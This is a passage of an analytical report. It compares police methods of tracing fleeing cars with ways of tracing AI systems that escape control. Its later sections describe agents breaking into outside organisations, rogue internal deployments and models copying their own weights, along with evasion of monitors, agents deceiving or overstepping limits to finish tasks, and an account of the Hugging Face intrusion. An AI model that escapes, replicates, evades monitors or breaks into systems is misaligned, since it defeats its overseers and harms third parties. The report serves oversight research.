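An owner-onus rule also works only if police can find the owner. In New Zealand, a car can end up with no registered owner if the seller tells the transport agency about the sale without giving the buyer's details and the buyer never comes forward. The new owner can't renew the car's annual licence, but can still put it through its safety inspection and pay road user charges, a distance-based tax on some vehicles, without the authorities knowing who owns it. Other buyers give false or incorrect details when they register.

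Police asked for a new law requiring every car to be registered to an identifiable person. The ministry replied that the law already required this and that the agency needed to run the register better. If the ministry was right, the weakness was in enforcement. The register can become inaccurate each time a car is sold, and the error may go unnoticed until police go to the wrong address or find no address listed.

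### When the plate leads to someone who can't help

Even if the register is accurate and every owner is honest, tracing a driver through the registered owner fails when the owner has no connection with the driver.

A stolen car's own plates lead police only to the victim. False plates may carry a number that belongs to no car, or to a similar car whose owner has no connection to the one that fled. An unregistered car may have no owner on record. The Commission concluded that the 2006 law had limited use in all of these cases. Police then have to prove by ordinary means who was driving, and the Commission thought they were very unlikely to succeed unless they found the car and driver soon afterwards.

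Even under the stricter current Act, an owner who believes the car was stolen need only say so, while an owner who doesn't know who was driving must provide a long list of details. This is fair to victims of theft, but it also gives a dishonest owner an easy way to avoid providing those details. Police can check whether and when the owner reported the theft, however, and a false declaration was punishable by up to three years in prison at the time of the Commission's review.

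The Commission suspected that a substantial number of fleeing cars were stolen, unregistered or falsely plated, but it had no count because so many of these cases went unrecorded. The available figures are consistent with that suspicion but don't settle it. The Commission's earlier *Police pursuits Report 2003* found that stolen cars were the reason for about a quarter of Queensland's chases from 1997 to 2002. In a sample of recorded evasions from 2008 to 2010, police knew at the time that the car was being used unlawfully in only 12% of cases. The second figure leaves out cars whose theft police hadn't yet discovered and evasions that officers never recorded, so the true share was probably higher.

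The share makes a large difference to the overall result, as an invented example shows. Suppose that police identify 80% of drivers who flee in properly registered cars, and 20% of drivers who flee in stolen or falsely plated ones:

| Stolen or falsely plated cars, per 100 that flee | Drivers identified in properly registered cars | Drivers identified in the other cars | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
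| 30 | 56 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 62% |
| 60 | 32 of 40 | 12 of 60 | 44% |

The overall rate falls by 18 percentage points even though the police are just as good at tracing each kind of car as before. For the same reason, a force that reports a 62% success rate may just have fewer car thieves than one that reports 44%, and may be no better at tracing.

The Commission considered whether a change like this explained the fall in solved evasions from 74% to 63%. With the invented rates above, the share of untraceable cars would have to rise by about 18 percentage points to cause a drop of that size. Recorded offences of unlawfully using a vehicle had declined over the period, so the Commission looked for other explanations. That seems reasonable, although the number of stolen cars in the state is only a rough guide to how many of them flee from police.

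Car theft in Queensland has since risen. A Queensland Government (2026) statement cites insurance industry figures in which car theft claims doubled from 3,434 in 2015 to 6,919 in 2024, then fell to about 6,100 in 2025. The statement is partisan and blames the previous government for the rise, but the claim counts come from insurers. If the share of fleeing cars that were stolen also rose, Queensland police could be identifying a smaller share of drivers than in 2010 despite having a stronger law.

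### Do people who plan to flee choose these cars?

In the invented example, the mix of cars is a matter of luck, but drivers who expect to run from the police could change it on purpose by stealing a car or putting someone else's plates on their own.

Most fleeing drivers don't seem to think far ahead. The New Zealand ministry cites interviews with 40 people who had been in police pursuits as drivers or passengers. They had rarely planned to flee. A large majority said the decision was about not getting caught for something else, such as being in a stolen car or breaking the conditions of a licence. Drink or drugs had contributed to the decision for 45%. Queensland's coroner also described fleeing drivers as highly impulsive.

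These drivers usually had the stolen car before they decided to flee. Even so, a disproportionate number of the cars that flee police are untraceable, because someone in a stolen car has more reason to run than someone with a broken tail light.

A smaller group may well choose their cars with escape in mind. The Commission found that 10% of identified evaders had fled more than once and accounted for 23% of offences. Some of them had presumably learned what a plate can reveal, though the Commission didn't report whether they were more likely to use stolen cars. The count omits people who were never identified, and careful planners would be among the hardest to catch.

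Better tracing could also lead drivers to plan ahead. If Queensland's stricter law makes it too risky to flee in one's own car, some drivers will stop for the police and others may get false plates. The identification rates from 2006 to 2010 come from the law's first years, when drivers had had little time to adapt. This is a reason to be cautious about applying the police evidence to AI, because copying a closely guarded model takes preparation, and a thief who prepares the theft can also prepare to avoid being traced.

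### Finding the car without finding the driver

Police often find a stolen car later and return it to its owner, but they may still not know who was driving when it fled. A witness or a camera can also identify the thief without anyone ever finding the car.

Recovery rates for stolen cars don't show how often police identify the drivers, because a police force could return nine out of ten stolen cars and still identify very few of the people who drove them. Falling theft figures don't measure recovery or identification either. For example, the Queensland Government reported 3.2% fewer victims of car theft in 2025 than in 2024, but that figure counts everyone whose car was stolen, whether or not they got it back or police identified the thief.

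A recovered car can still help an investigation. The Commission recommended giving police clear authority to seize or move an abandoned car they suspected had been used to evade them. Fingerprints or belongings left inside might then link a person to the car. But people other than the driver may have touched it, and the thief may have had hours to wipe it down. It is better to find a stolen car while the thief is still in it, and to do that police need to know its current location.

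## Following a vehicle with a tracker instead of a patrol car

On 26 October 2026, police in Marysville, Washington, learned that a car with a stolen number plate was driving through their city. The car was also stolen, so registration records could have led them only to theft victims. KIRO 7's *Two arrested after stolen vehicle tracked via GPS in Marysville* (2026) reports that police stuck a GPS tag on the car before trying to stop it. The driver sped off, and police dropped back and followed the tag's signal. The car broke down after the driver tried to avoid a strip of tyre spikes, and officers caught both occupants on foot.

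The police could follow the tag's signal to the car and identify the driver by arresting them. They didn't have to find the owner or persuade the owner to say who was driving, so an owner-onus rule would have made no difference. But they had to reach the car while the driver was still in it or close by.

### From the launcher to the arrest

The Marysville tag was made by StarChase, which CJTEC describes as the only company selling GPS tags that police can fire at a car. *Pursuit Technology Impact Assessment* (Gaither, Gabriele and colleagues, 2017), an outside evaluation from Johns Hopkins University, describes the system. A compressed-air launcher behind the patrol car's grille holds two tags, each with a GPS unit and a spongy, adhesive tip. The officer arms the launcher, waits about ten seconds for the adhesive to warm up, aims with a green laser and fires. Once attached, the tag sends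 its position every three to five seconds to a map that officers and dispatchers can watch.

The officers then usually drop back so the driver thinks they have given up. This gives the officers time to choose where to arrest the driver. One police force in the evaluation sent unmarked cars after the tagged vehicle and boxed it in when it stopped.

Getting close enough to fire the tracker is difficult, since CJTEC puts its range at 20 to 25 feet. *Pursuit Management* (Fischbach, Hadsdy and McCall, 2013), the company's own report, has an appendix by Geoffrey Alpert, a criminologist who rode along with Arizona state police. Officers told him they sometimes had to drive within 20 feet of a car travelling at 80 to 100 miles an hour. Tagging a car that is already fleeing can therefore require a short chase at least as dangerous as the long one it replaces.

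It is safer to tag the car before the driver knows the police are interested, as the Marysville officers did. Some Arizona officers had started doing something similar. When they spotted a stolen car, they called for any nearby patrol car with a launcher before signalling the driver to stop.

### What the company counted and what outsiders found

The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, funded both studies. Fischbach and colleagues report that police caught the suspect in more than 80% of cases, that drivers slowed to within 10 miles an hour of the speed limit in under two minutes on average, and that nobody was hurt. These results come from 36 cases, all with a tag that stuck, so the capture rate doesn't account for shots that missed.

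The company also dropped its plan for a control group, saying that national pursuit statistics already existed, and estimated that it learned of only 60% of the times police used the system. CJTEC has since cited the 80% figure, and StarChase's *2023 PERF Report*, a page on the company's website, lists it among the findings of the Police Executive Research Forum. In both places, the figure apparently comes from the same 36 cases.

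The average of under two minutes also depends on counting the 13 drivers who never broke the speed limit as taking no time to slow down. The 18 drivers for whom the report gives a slowing time took a little over three minutes on average, partly because one took 15. Half of the 18 slowed within about two minutes. Still, these are measured speeds, and they support what jail inmates had told researchers about slowing down once the police were out of sight.

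Gaither and colleagues provide better evidence on arrests because they also counted the failures. They contacted ten police forces, starting from StarChase's list of customers, and studied the three that had used the system most. The data cover 173 pursuits between 2012 and 2015 in which officers fired at least one tag. A tag "worked" if it stuck to the car and sent back its position:

| Police force | Pursuits | Tag worked | Suspect caught when tag worked | Suspect caught when tag failed | Suspect caught overall |
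|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City of about 1 million | 46 | 28 | 27 of 28 | 18 of 18 | 98% |
| State force, mostly rural | 35 | 23 | 18 of 23 | 4 of 12 | 63% |
| City of about 250,000 | 92 | 41 | 25 of 41 | 15 of 51 | 43% |
| All three | 173 | 92 | 70 of 92 (76%) | 37 of 81 (46%) | 62% |

The tag worked in 53% of pursuits. Other forces report similar rates, with 55% in Austin, Texas, according to Alpert, and 60% in Menlo Park, California, according to Guessing Headlights' *Menlo Park Police Used a GPS Dart to Track a Stolen Car*, an article on a motoring website. Police caught a suspect with the help of a working tag in 70 of the 173 pursuits, or about 40%. This rate is half the company's headline rate and more useful to a police chief deciding whether to buy the system.

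In the larger city, the tag made no measurable difference because officers caught nearly everyone anyway. The city's policy allowed officers to keep chasing, which may explain why they caught every driver when tags failed. Some drivers may also have stopped because they heard the tag hit the car. Austin police showed Alpert videos of this happening.

The smaller city is a better test. Its officers could chase only violent felons, and a team of unmarked cars followed the suspect whether or not the tag worked. Police caught 61% of suspects with a working tag and 29% without one. Part of this gap may come from differences between drivers, since someone who swerves too much for an officer to tag is probably also harder to follow. Gaither and colleagues had no data on pursuits where officers didn't use the system, so the evaluation can't show how many more suspects police catch by buying it.

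Tags were better at finding cars than people. The two smaller forces recorded both outcomes. In 64 pursuits with a working tag, they recovered the car in 60 but caught a suspect in only 43. They recovered the car in at least 17 of the 21 pursuits where they caught nobody. The National Institute of Justice's *Case Study of a GPS Tracking Tool* (2017) concludes that the system can reduce the number of high-speed chases but won't eliminate them.

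### Transmitters hidden before the theft

If a car's owner fits a tracker in advance, police don't have to attach one while the car is moving. The best-known product is LoJack, originally a small radio transmitter that an installer hid in the car. If a thief took the car, the owner told the police, who activated the transmitter and followed its signal. Nothing on the outside showed which cars had one.

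Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied how the LoJack tracker affected car theft in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998). The company needed regulators' approval in each market, so LoJack reached different American cities in different years. Ayres and Levitt used this timing to compare changes in car theft in cities with and without it. They found that theft fell sharply where LoJack was available. Other crimes hardly changed, which makes it less likely that a general improvement in policing or the economy explains the drop.

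They estimated that in large cities, each additional percentage point of cars with LoJack reduced car theft by about 20%. The effect may be this large because the risk builds up for people who steal many cars. If 1% of cars have LoJack, a thief has a 1% chance of taking one in a single theft, but about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of taking at least one in 100 thefts. Someone like the Snohomish County thief who stole more than 100 cars in a year would probably have taken one.

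This calculation makes the estimate more plausible but doesn't confirm its size, and the data are from the 1980s and 1990s. The mechanism matters more here than the size. Because thieves couldn't tell which cars had LoJack, they had to treat every car as a risk, so owners without it benefited too. Ayres and Levitt calculated that buyers received less than a tenth of the total benefit to society. A visible device would probably have protected the car it was in and led thieves to steal other cars instead.

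Many newer cars have a built-in connection that can serve the same purpose. General Motors' OnStar service can track a stolen car, and it can also intervene by slowing the car remotely and preventing the thief from restarting it. CJTEC warns that police may struggle to reach the service provider or the owner in time. An owner who is asleep when the car is stolen may not report it until morning.

### Cameras, helicopters and drones

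Plate-reading cameras can find a stolen car without a tracker if the police know which plate to look for. They won't flag the car if the thief has switched to a plate that nobody has reported stolen. Cameras and tags can also work together. In one of StarChase's cases, a plate reader identified a stolen car, and an officer tagged it when the driver fled. The tag tracked the car between cameras, and police from a neighbouring area helped to stop it.

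A helicopter crew can follow a car without tagging it, and can keep following the driver if they get out and run, which would help when a tag leads police to an empty car. In *Slowing the Pursuit*, an older police trade article, Alpert puts the arrest rate at 95 to 98% when a helicopter tracks the suspect. That is much higher than the rate with tags, but the two groups of pursuits probably differ. Most pursuits last less than five minutes, according to CJTEC, so many end before a helicopter arrives, and it joins only those in which police have already kept the suspect in sight.

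Drones are cheaper and can be closer. In July 2026, *Calif. Teen Seeking Police Chase Tracked by Drone Instead* (2026) reported that police in Palm Springs had used one to follow a teenager accused of trying to bait officers into a chase. The teenager was apparently on an electric motorcycle, and StarChase's tags are meant for four-wheeled vehicles. The case shows that a drone can replace a chase, but one success is little evidence of how often drones lose people.

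### What a tag needs in order to work

The police must tag the car before it gets away, unless somebody has already fitted a tracker. A launcher is no use if the thief drove away an hour ago. This limits how far tags can make up for a stolen or false plate, because an officer first has to notice the car and get behind it.

The tag also has to stay on, and the driver must not be able to find or remove it. Cold and wet weather weaken the adhesive. One force in the Johns Hopkins evaluation publicized its new tags heavily and later regretted it, because many suspects had learned to remove or defeat them. Publicity helped LoJack, because knowing that some cars had hidden transmitters didn't help a thief find one. For the same reason, American investigators have hidden trackers in shipments of AI chips.

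Finally, someone has to be ready to act on the signal. In another of StarChase's cases, an officer thought a tag had missed a stolen car, but it had bounced off the road and stuck to the underside. By the time anyone checked the signal, the suspect had gone, though it did lead police to a place they hadn't known about where thieves dumped cars. By contrast, when a driver fled from Iowa into Nebraska, the Nebraska state patrol already had training on the system, so its officers could log in, track the car into a state park and help with the arrest.

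A tag lets police wait for a safer moment to make an arrest, but they still need to act quickly. The longest tracking period in StarChase's 36 cases was 50 minutes, and many lasted less than ten. These cases provide no evidence that police could leave a tagged car overnight and find the driver in the morning.

### Privacy, warrants and stored locations

A tracker on a car can reveal whom its occupants visit, where they worship and which political meetings they attend. In 2012 the US Supreme Court ruled that police conduct a search under the Constitution when they attach a GPS device to a car to gather information. In that case, police had tracked a suspected drug dealer for 28 days without a valid warrant.

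Police can search without a warrant in an emergency, such as when a suspect is about to escape. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union, which often opposes police surveillance, accepts that this exception can cover a tag fired during a chase. In an interview for Urgent Communications' *Policymakers must ensure that the privacy pendulum does not swing so far*, Stanley reasoned that police may go ahead without a warrant when getting one would be unsafe or unworkable. In a 2014 post reproduced in StarChase's *4th Amendment*, Stanley attached conditions, including that the officer have the equivalent of probable cause before the chase begins.

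This defence weakens the longer the police wait. Gaither and colleagues warn that if officers end a pursuit and then track the car for hours or days, the emergency exception may no longer apply. Arguing that brief tracking is too minor to count as a search is also risky. In a case about Google location records, an appeals panel found that police had not conducted a search when they obtained two hours of data. The full appeals court reheard the case and split evenly. The Supreme Court then set aside the full court's judgment and held that police access to such records is a search, according to FBT Gibbons' *The Fourth Amendment's Future Hasn't Been Written Yet*, a law firm's summary.

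Police who want to delay apprehending a suspect can ask a judge for a warrant while the tag is transmitting. In a Washington murder investigation, detectives obtained a ten-day warrant to track a suspect's vehicles and then a ten-day extension. The state's supreme court ruled in 2003 that they needed a warrant and allowed the evidence because they had one. Such a warrant lets police lawfully track a suspect for a fixed period before apprehending them, and police must justify continuing beyond it.

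Plate cameras raise a broader objection because they record every passing car, and almost none of the drivers are suspects. The records are also becoming more revealing. Chemello (2026), in *New Surveillance Tech Just Dropped*, describes companies combining vehicle information with signals from phones and other devices into an "electronic signature" that could be used to track people.

Limiting how long police keep camera records can protect the other drivers on camera, which a warrant to follow one car doesn't do. A camera system that checks each plate against a list of wanted cars, and soon deletes the plates that don't match, can still alert police when a listed car goes by. But police could no longer look up where a car had been before anyone reported it stolen. Keeping records for a few days would preserve some of that ability, but it would also mean storing the movements of many people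 who had done nothing wrong.

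## Five ways an AI system can end up outside its operator's control

A driver who sees a police signal and keeps going has fled, and everyone involved knows when it happened. AI systems rarely get such a signal. An agent may cross a boundary months before anyone notices, and a stolen file can't disobey anything. Flight therefore needs a different definition for AI, and five cases help to test one:

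- An agent runs on its operator's machines but breaks into someone else's.
- A model runs without permission on computers that its operator owns or rents.
- A model copies its own weights to machines its operator doesn't control (self-exfiltration).
- People steal the weights.
- A developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download and run them.

A developer who publishes weights has given them away on purpose, so a good definition should leave that case out.

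### What counts as flight

Defining flight as an AI system's attempt to escape would exclude stolen weights, which don't try to do anything, and would be hard to apply to agents, because people disagree about what agents are trying to do. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that its agents had broken into real organisations during tests. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) objected to calling this "going rogue", because the agents were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Even if the commentator was right, the organisations still needed to stop the intrusions.

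Loss of control can also be defined by its consequences. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. That definition suits emergency planning, but it leaves out theft in which the thief fully controls the stolen model.

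*AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, comes closer. It defines a rogue deployment as a developer's model running without the developer's safety measures, whether the AI, an employee or a hacker is responsible. This covers unauthorised runs, self-exfiltration and theft. It doesn't cover an agent that breaks into another company while all its operator's safety measures are on but inadequate. Taken literally, it also includes any published model that a stranger runs without the publisher's safeguards.

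A definition based on permission covers all five cases. An AI system is in flight while it is stored, runs or acts somewhere without the permission of someone entitled to refuse. A developer can refuse to let others run a model it has kept private, and the owner of a computer can refuse to let others use it. Running published weights on one's own computer isn't flight, because the publisher has already agreed. If an agent running on those weights copies itself onto hacked servers, it is in flight, because the servers' owners haven't agreed.

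An AI system usually escapes from its own operator, who wants it stopped, whereas a fleeing car's registered owner may want to protect the driver. The operator is therefore more like the owner of a stolen car, although a company may still keep quiet about the escape to avoid embarrassment or a lawsuit.

The cases also differ in who would answer for the system and in how well the six assumptions behind later apprehension hold:

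| | Agent acts on outside systems | Unauthorised run | Self-exfiltration | Stolen weights | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpart of the registered owner | The operator | The company that owns or rents the computers | The developer, who may not know where the model is | The developer, as victim | Whoever runs the model |
| Possible plate | Network address, customer account | Job records, bills, staff credentials | Model fingerprint, account on a rented machine | Model fingerprint | None that identifies the user |
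| Does switching off the operator's machines end it? | Usually | Yes, if it's the right machines | No | No | Only that user's copy |
| Stopping at once does harm that waiting avoids | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Not flight |
| Others can read an identifier | Partly | Yes, inside the company | Doubtful | Doubtful | Not flight |
| The identifier leads to someone accountable | Yes | Yes | To the developer only | To the victim only | Not flight |
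| It stays one thing that people can find | Mostly | Mostly, so far | No | No | Not flight |
| The harm meanwhile is tolerable | Depends on the target | If the run is small | Doubtful | Depends on the model | Not flight |
| Later capture ends it and deters flight | Ends it; deterrence unknown | Ends it; deterrence unknown | No | Doesn't end it; may deter thieves | Not flight |

### Agents that act on outside systems

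This has already happened several times. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, an AI safety newsletter, report that OpenAI's own models carried out the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which a model could conceivably have reached the internet. Among these runs, according to McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest break-in was in April, and Anthropic apparently didn't know about it until the review.

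Fortune reports that during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence. An operator who wants to reconstruct events later will therefore need logs that the agent can't alter.

Switching off the operator's machines normally stops such an agent, although it can't undo a break-in or remove anything the agent left behind. The operator usually loses only some work by doing this, so an operator who knows what the agent is doing has little reason to wait. Tracing matters more to the victim, who sees the break-in but may not know whose agent it is.

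The victim could start with the network address the commands came from or the account the agent used. The underlying model is a less reliable clue. Collins (2026) reports in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* that the AI security lab Irregular saw agents switch the model they were running on without anyone telling them to. An investigator who correctly identified the new model could still contact a developer that had nothing to do with the start of the attack.

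### Unauthorised runs inside AI companies

The best evidence on unauthorised runs comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In May 2026 it published its first Frontier Risk Report, after studying the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's summary of the findings, *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, which METR defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. But they couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down.

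The motive was fairly mundane. When agents faced hard tasks, they often deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. More computing power would help them finish such tasks. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a commentary on the findings, reports that METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a hostile model. He found that an agent could probably obtain enough unmonitored computing power to run about one copy of a leading model, but he expected the company to catch it within days, or weeks at most. The agents were bad at judging how to avoid detection. Given 32 strategies, half of them effective, Anthropic's best internal models did little better than guessing at which ones worked.

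Rein was better at it and got past existing monitors with modest effort. METR adds that the monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Current models do their hardest reasoning in written text that a monitor can read, so planning in private would be much harder for them.

The company's own records also help locate the system. An unauthorised run has to use somebody's credentials and somebody's computers, and it leaves traces in cloud logs, bills and network data. As 80,000 Hours points out, an agent trying to survive an investigation would have to keep all of these consistent. This is the closest AI counterpart to a correctly registered car, because the company knows which machines it owns or rents and its records tie each job to an account. On rented machines, the cloud provider has a second set of records and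 can shut the job down itself.

Redwood Research argues that unauthorised runs may be harder to prevent than the removal of weights, but easier to end. A developer can limit how much data leaves the building, but it is harder to stop a model that already has access to its own weights from running itself again. However, the developer knows where its data centre is and can shut it down completely if necessary. A full shutdown would be expensive, so the developer has a reason to trace the run first and stop only the machines involved.

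Waiting still has risks. Redwood thinks even ten chips for one hour could let a model take thousands of unrestricted actions while it looks for a more lasting foothold. METR's reassuring findings are from early 2026, and METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months".

In a December 2025 study described in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported a real-world incident in which an experimental agent broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. The incident is related to a model running hidden copies of itself, but is still far from it.

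### Models that copy themselves

A model has to do several difficult things to keep running outside its operator's machines. RepliBench, a set of tests published in 2025 by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, divides these into four abilities: getting hold of the weights, installing them on new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and staying on those computers for a long time. It has 86 tasks in 20 families. Black and colleagues concluded that the five leading models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, but could already do many of the parts and were improving quickly.

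RepliBench scored those parts separately. A year later, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them together. The team at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, told agents to break into a second computer, copy a model's weights and supporting software onto it, and start the model there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

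Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 attempts to copy the published weights of a Qwen model from Alibaba. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36. Both copied Qwen weights because they had no access to their own. The Qwen models copied their own weights, and the best of them succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused the task, as one Qwen model did in 77 of 124 runs.

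Palisade also tested whether the copies could make more copies. Given a single instruction on a computer in Canada, a Qwen model spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without further human help.

The conditions were easy. The researchers built each target with one simple weakness and no defences, and they told the agents which computer to attack. Every target also had the powerful chips needed to run the model. Air and colleagues acknowledge that few computers reachable over the internet have such chips, and that finding vulnerable ones, which they didn't test at scale, would probably be the main obstacle in practice.

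Security experts were interested but not alarmed. In The Guardian's *‘No one has done this in the wild’* (2026), Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and pointed out that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for each new copy would be very noticeable. Michał Woźniak, an independent expert, said that viruses had been copying themselves for decades and that the paper did not worry him. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant, told Live Science that he was more worried about criminals using agents for ordinary hacking.

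O'Reilly's point about traffic is strong for a bank or an office but weaker for the companies that have suitable chips, because, as Air and colleagues note, they move large models around all the time. In some of the Palisade runs, the agent downloaded the published weights from the internet instead of copying them from the first machine. The large download would still need explaining, but it would come from a site that AI developers use every day.

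A more basic limitation is that nobody in these tests took a closely guarded model out of the company that owned it. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to the weights, so an agent would have to persuade or deceive at least one more person. Models have sometimes tried to leave in controlled experiments. Air and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials after researchers trained it on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% in the comparison group. The AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as success rates rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

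In October 2026, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) still classed full escape as hypothetical, but counted breaking in and breaking out as having already happened. That seems right for guarded models, though the remaining obstacles to full escape are getting smaller for published ones.

The same month, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at whether a model could spread without specialised chips. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, they tested small models on cheap internet-connected hardware, such as Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion weights got an AI model running on eight of the nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. Stronger models, starting with GLM-5.2, could do the whole sequence, though Deccan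 Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps from the tests.

Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and that small replicators may be possible soon afterwards. This is an extrapolation from simplified tests, so the date could easily be wrong. But the prospect of small replicators weakens the comparison with cars, because TV boxes, unlike cars, are not registered.

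Such a replicator would be slow, with the number of copies doubling over days. If it doubled every three days and didn't run out of vulnerable devices, one copy would still become about 1,000 in a month. The Palisade agents needed only 30 to 60 minutes per copy. A typical company takes 10 days to detect an intruder, according to figures from the security firm Mandiant that Air and colleagues cite. Even a one-night delay could give responders many more machines to find, and switching off the original machine would not stop the copies.

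### Stolen and published weights

Theft doesn't depend on any new AI ability, because people can break into a company or work with someone inside it. The two-person rule that obstructs a model also obstructs a dishonest employee. Redwood Research expects simple limits on outgoing data to make it much easier to detect weights leaving a data centre. A hacker who can't get the weights out may still be able to run the model inside the data centre and use it remotely. The developer could end that intrusion by shutting down its own machines, but this wouldn't stop a thief who already has a copy.

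After a theft, a model fingerprint might show that a suspicious system is running the stolen weights, much as a chassis number identifies a stolen car, but it wouldn't reveal who took them. The thief can train the model further to remove its safety training, as Redwood points out, so the copy may soon behave differently from the original.

Published weights are different because the developer has given up the right to refuse access. Somani and colleagues warn that dangerous behaviour in open models is harder to detect, since people can use and modify them with little oversight. That is a good reason to be careful about publishing a dangerous model, but it doesn't make every user a fugitive, because the developer chose to make the weights available.

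The distinction is hard to draw when somebody uses published weights to build an agent that spreads through other people's computers. The agent is in flight, but no company has lost a model or is looking for one. Investigators who recognised the weights could trace them only to the publisher, since anyone could have downloaded them.

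## How the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion was traced to OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face could see what the intruder was doing but didn't know who was behind it. This makes the case a good test of attribution, though a fairly easy one because the models ran on machines OpenAI controlled and the company admitted responsibility within a day or so of working out what had happened.

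Most public information about the tracing comes from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. OpenAI has reason to present its response favourably, but several details in the report are unflattering.

### Eleven days from the first break-in to a name

| Date in July | Outside OpenAI | Inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Agents break into an application on Modal, a cloud platform | Unaware |
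| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects and stops them | Unaware |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack, attacker unknown | Learns of the attack |
| 17 | Hugging Face receives OpenAI's enquiry | Asks, as a customer, whether its data is affected |
| 19 | | Security alert; staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 | Hugging Face confirms matching evidence | Connects its agents to the attack |
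| 21 | | Discloses its role publicly |
| 23 | | Reports the models shut down |
| 29 | | Finds and shuts down one more checkpoint |

The 11 days run from the break-in on Modal to 20 July, which was nine days after the first break-in at Hugging Face. On 26 May, other OpenAI agents had already used leaked Hugging Face credentials to create files on the platform, but OpenAI has found no evidence connecting that activity with the later attack.

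Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which let it reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. The company still couldn't tell whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or a model that anyone could download, and it had no suspect when it reported the attack to law enforcement.

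The next day, four days after the attack ended, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask about its own data. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack.

### How the two investigations met

The alert on 19 July was about unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems, not about Hugging Face. The agents had also been attacking those systems, but OpenAI states that this activity played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no such alert, and it's unclear what else would have prompted OpenAI to investigate.

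Investigators then found that the agents had been storing files in somebody's account on an outside service. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so on 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. It had also found the same account during its investigation, along with the hostname, or network name, of an OpenAI server.

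The first two matches could have other explanations. Several people can hold the same stolen credentials, and a stranger could have used the outside account because its login had leaked publicly. The hostname is harder to explain another way because the server was OpenAI's. Coincidence is unlikely to account for all three matches, and OpenAI could also check them against its records of what each agent had done.

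Those records allowed much finer attribution than the outside evidence did. METR and Redwood Research staff examined them for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board and that about 700 of those had joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. The reviewers could trace most messages to the individual run that produced them. Hugging Face could not have established any of this from its own logs.

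The discovery was less like a plate check than like a car owner finding a stranger's wallet on the back seat, ringing the number inside and learning that the stranger was robbed last week. If Hugging Face already had the hostname on 17 July and had mentioned it then, OpenAI would probably have recognised its own server three days earlier. OpenAI's report doesn't give the date Hugging Face found the hostname.

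### The earlier alarms

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders correctly traced the activity to the hacking evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

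On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, responders found that somebody had taken control of it. They took the service offline and rebuilt it. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling that response didn't understand why the message board mattered. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet.

Of these, the June alert casts the most doubt on the idea that better attribution would solve the problem. OpenAI knew whose agents they were and which test they belonged to, and could have switched them off with little loss. Catching agents later depends on someone following up, but OpenAI let these continue without monitoring them closely enough to notice what they did next.

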